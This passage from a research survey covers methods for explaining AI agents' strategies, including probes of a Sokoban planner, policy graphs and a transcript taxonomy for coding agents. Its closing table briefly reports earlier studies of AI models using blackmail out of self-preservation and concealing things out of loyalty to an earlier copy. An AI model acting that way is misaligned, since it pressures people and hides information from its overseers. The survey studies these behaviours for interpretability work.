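| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance can push the agent off the short route. Their success also varied widely from one direction to another. The probes' directions still did better in every layer, most clearly for the agent's own route. After the intervention, the agent's decoded plan also followed the long route, which suggests that the intervention changed the plan and not just the next move.

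How the agent developed during training fits this explanation. Bush and colleagues examined versions of the network saved throughout the first 50 million training steps. The versions with more readable plans also gained more from extra time to think, as we would expect if the agent plans.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a Sokoban network does this. The network stores planned pushes in separate channels, one or more for each direction. The connections between channels extend a route from one square to the next. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.

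A step attribution could miss the agent's plan. If the agent always solves a level, its value curve is flat, but a probe can still detect the plan. The evidence is limited to small networks and simple games, though, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Patterns across many states and transcripts

Another approach describes what an agent does in many situations without examining its activations. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarizes a policy as a graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. A reader can follow the arrows to predict what the agent will do next.

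The method first groups states by the agent's action. It then checks whether any feature of the states still makes a difference to the expected reward within a group. For a feature that is either present or absent, its importance is

I = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁),

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states. If I is far enough from zero, the method splits the group.

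Suppose the key is on the left in half of the rooms and on the right in the rest. The agent that always takes the leftmost object does the same thing in every room, so all the rooms start in one group. Their average value is 1 when the key is on the left and 0 otherwise, which gives I = (0 − 1) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = −0.5. The method splits the group in two, and the graph then shows the agent taking the leftmost object in both cases but reaching an open door in only one.

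The agent that recognizes keys takes the left object in some rooms and the right object in others, so its rooms start in two groups. The key is always in the same place within each group, so neither group splits further. The graphs therefore differ between the two strategies, but only because the key's position varies across the recorded rooms.

Topin and Veloso's method is for agents that always choose the same action in a given state. It also needs states that consist of separate features, and it assumes that states with similar values lead to similar behaviour. A coding agent's transcript would first have to be translated into such features.

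*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a vocabulary that could provide one. Its taxonomy, Act-ONOMY, divides ten broad actions, such as planning, reasoning and executing, into 120 detailed categories. A language model reads a transcript and labels passages in each turn. The label totals form a behavioural profile of the agent.

Gao and colleagues compared 100 transcripts from each of three systems, two of which, SWE-agent and HyperAgent, repair software. Executing made up 29.5% of the labels for SWE-agent and 17.3% for HyperAgent, while reasoning made up 15.7% and 24.0%. These differences may reflect how the systems usually work, but the researchers note that the sampled bugs could also explain part of them.

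They also looked for a pattern linked to failure. In one unsuccessful run, SWE-agent wrote that it should test its changes, noted that it couldn't run the server it needed, and submitted the repair anyway. They then examined 16 successful and 16 failed runs. The agent noted a similar limit on testing and still submitted in four of the failures and one of the successes. If this pattern were unrelated to the result, it would still lean towards failure at least this strongly about 17% of the time.

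Reflection also made up more of the labels in the last three turns of failed runs (9.5%) than of successful runs (2.8%), with a 95% interval for the difference of 1.2 to 12.2 points. But harder bugs could cause both the reflection and the failures. Gao and colleagues conclude that their detailed categories need further validation for use in diagnosis.

### Three tests for a claim about strategy

A step attribution can suggest a hypothesis about an agent's strategy, such as the first section's hypothesis that the coding agent blames whichever function appears first in the error message. Such a hypothesis should pass three tests.

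If the agent's strategy is to blame the first-named function, it should do so in many runs and on different bugs, more often than it would if the order made no difference. Recurrence alone is not enough to show this strategy, because an agent that diagnoses bugs correctly would produce the same pattern if the first-named function is usually at fault.

A developer should test explanations of the agent's strategy in new situations where rival explanations imply different choices. For example, they should find bugs where the first-named function is not the cause and predict the agent's diagnosis before running the agent. This is equivalent to moving the key to the right.

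The developer should change the order of the functions in the message, leave the bug alone, and see whether the agent blames a different function. As a control, rewording the message without changing the order would show whether any edit has the same effect. Replacing the agent's diagnosis with a better one can show that the run depended on the diagnosis, but not that the order of the names led the agent to it.

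The table applies these tests to the main claims about agents in this and earlier sections.

| Claim and method | Recurrence | Prediction in changed situations | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain steps are critical in Pong (EDGE) | Passed in 500 new games | Not tested | Random actions lowered the win rate, but did not test why the agent acts as it does |
| A falling opponent distracts the runner (EDGE) | Not measured separately | Not tested | Passed: hiding the opponent raised the win rate |
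| A Breakout agent aims at tunnels (pixel saliency) | Not measured | Failed: the brightness did not follow the tunnel | No separate test |
| Coding agents lose their chance of success early (value curves) | Passed for two related agents | Not tested | Replay measured the losses, but not what led to the choices |
| Self-preservation statements drive blackmail (sentence resampling) | The statements recurred | Not tested | Failed: removing them had almost no effect |
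| Loyalty to an earlier copy encourages concealment (resampling and a changed note) | Passed within one scenario | Partly passed: a different author reduced concealment | Partly passed: removing the stated reason had a smaller effect |
| Submitting without verification leads to failure (Act-ONOMY) | Weak evidence | Not tested | Not tested |
| A Sokoban agent plans its route (probes) | Passed on 1,000 new episodes | Passed: the agent took the route in the altered plan | Passed, with random directions as a control |

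Policy graphs pass the recurrence test to the extent that they summarize many recorded states, and they can predict an agent's later actions in similar situations. But because a graph is built from recorded behaviour, testing whether its pattern holds more widely requires new situations.

The judges that read transcripts have not passed any of these tests for a strategy. Researchers have mostly scored them on whether they find a labelled step or suggest a successful repair. Return decomposition, hindsight credit and group comparisons have not passed the tests either, and most of the evidence for them is how well agents perform after training. A method could do well on all of these measures without distinguishing the agent that recognizes keys from the one that takes the leftmost object.
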